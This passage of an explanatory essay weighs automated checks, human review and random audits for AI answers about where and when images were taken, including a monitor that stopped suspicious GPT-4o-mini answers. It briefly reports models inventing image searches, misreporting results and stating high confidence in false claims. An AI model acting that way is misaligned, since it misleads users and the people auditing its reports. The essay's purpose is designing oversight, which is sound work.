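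A second automated check can reduce the number of flags that people have to review. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it keeps 3,200 of the 4,000 correct flags and 950 of the 9,500 false alarms. Reviewers then get 4,150 flags, 77% of them correct, but another 800 false claims go through. If the second check is a similar model given the same picture, the gain will probably be smaller, because it will repeat many of the same false alarms.

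The company could instead withhold every flagged claim without review, but users would lose 9,500 true statements. The company should at least compare this with withholding the same number of claims at random, since answering less often always reduces the number of errors. Gurram made this comparison for a monitor that stopped suspicious answers from GPT-4o-mini. Among tasks with a definite answer, the monitor stopped 186, of which the model had got 100 wrong when it ran without the monitor. Stopping 186 of these tasks at random would have been expected to catch 130 wrong answers.

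Human review works best on cases where a mistake would do the most harm or where good pieces of evidence conflict. SAFE-MR proposes giving reviewers a list of unresolved claims and missing provenance, but doesn't test whether this saves them time.

Reviewers need the evidence record as well as the answer. In Gurram's study, three people labelled 100 runs and agreed closely with one another, but they had seen only a description of each task. Their majority verdict differed on 18 runs from the verdict of a program that compared the answer with the correct tool results. Those results supported the program's verdict in 16 cases and the people's in none, and the other two cases were ambiguous.

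Reviewing flagged claims also can't show which false claims the check missed. In the original example, 86,500 claims pass and 1,000 of them (1.2%) are false. To estimate that rate, the company has to audit a random sample of the claims that passed. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 false claims, though the number could easily range from 5 to 18 by chance. With a sample this size, the company could tell if the error rate tripled after a new model came out, but not if it rose by a quarter.

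Auditors shouldn't know which claims the check has passed. The company can mix the random sample with flagged claims and hide the verdicts until the auditors have decided. It should also sample new pictures separately, because a check that does well on widely published photographs could fail during a breaking news event with little change in the overall error rate.

### If models learn to check themselves

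Many of the errors described so far come from models that couldn't or didn't run a real image search. A model that searches for copies, opens the pages and compares the dates might do everything in this design itself, and an outside check would then add extra work and false alarms.

Good evidence supports part of this objection. GPT-5's lead in the Tow Center test came partly from what looked like real image searches, and tools made the models in the EviScene test much better at justifying their answers. Invented searches may also become rarer, because better software can prevent many of them. The arithmetic also supports the objection. If only 1% of a model's claims are false, the check in the example produces about 12 false alarms for every false claim it catches, so it would be hard to justify running it on every answer.

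But a built-in search can return the same false captions that misled Google Lens's overviews, and a model can misreport a good result. GPT-5 was still frequently wrong, and CJR advises people to verify even the answers of chatbots that can search by image. Having the model look again is also poor protection if it keeps relying on a mistake it has already written down, as the models Lyu and colleagues tested often did.

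Someone also has to verify that the error rate is 1%, and the model's stated confidence can't establish that. In GeoContext, models stated high confidence in most of the false locations they accepted. As models improve, it therefore makes sense to check fewer answers but keep the random audits. The log comparison can continue on every answer, because it takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on how well anyone can interpret the picture.
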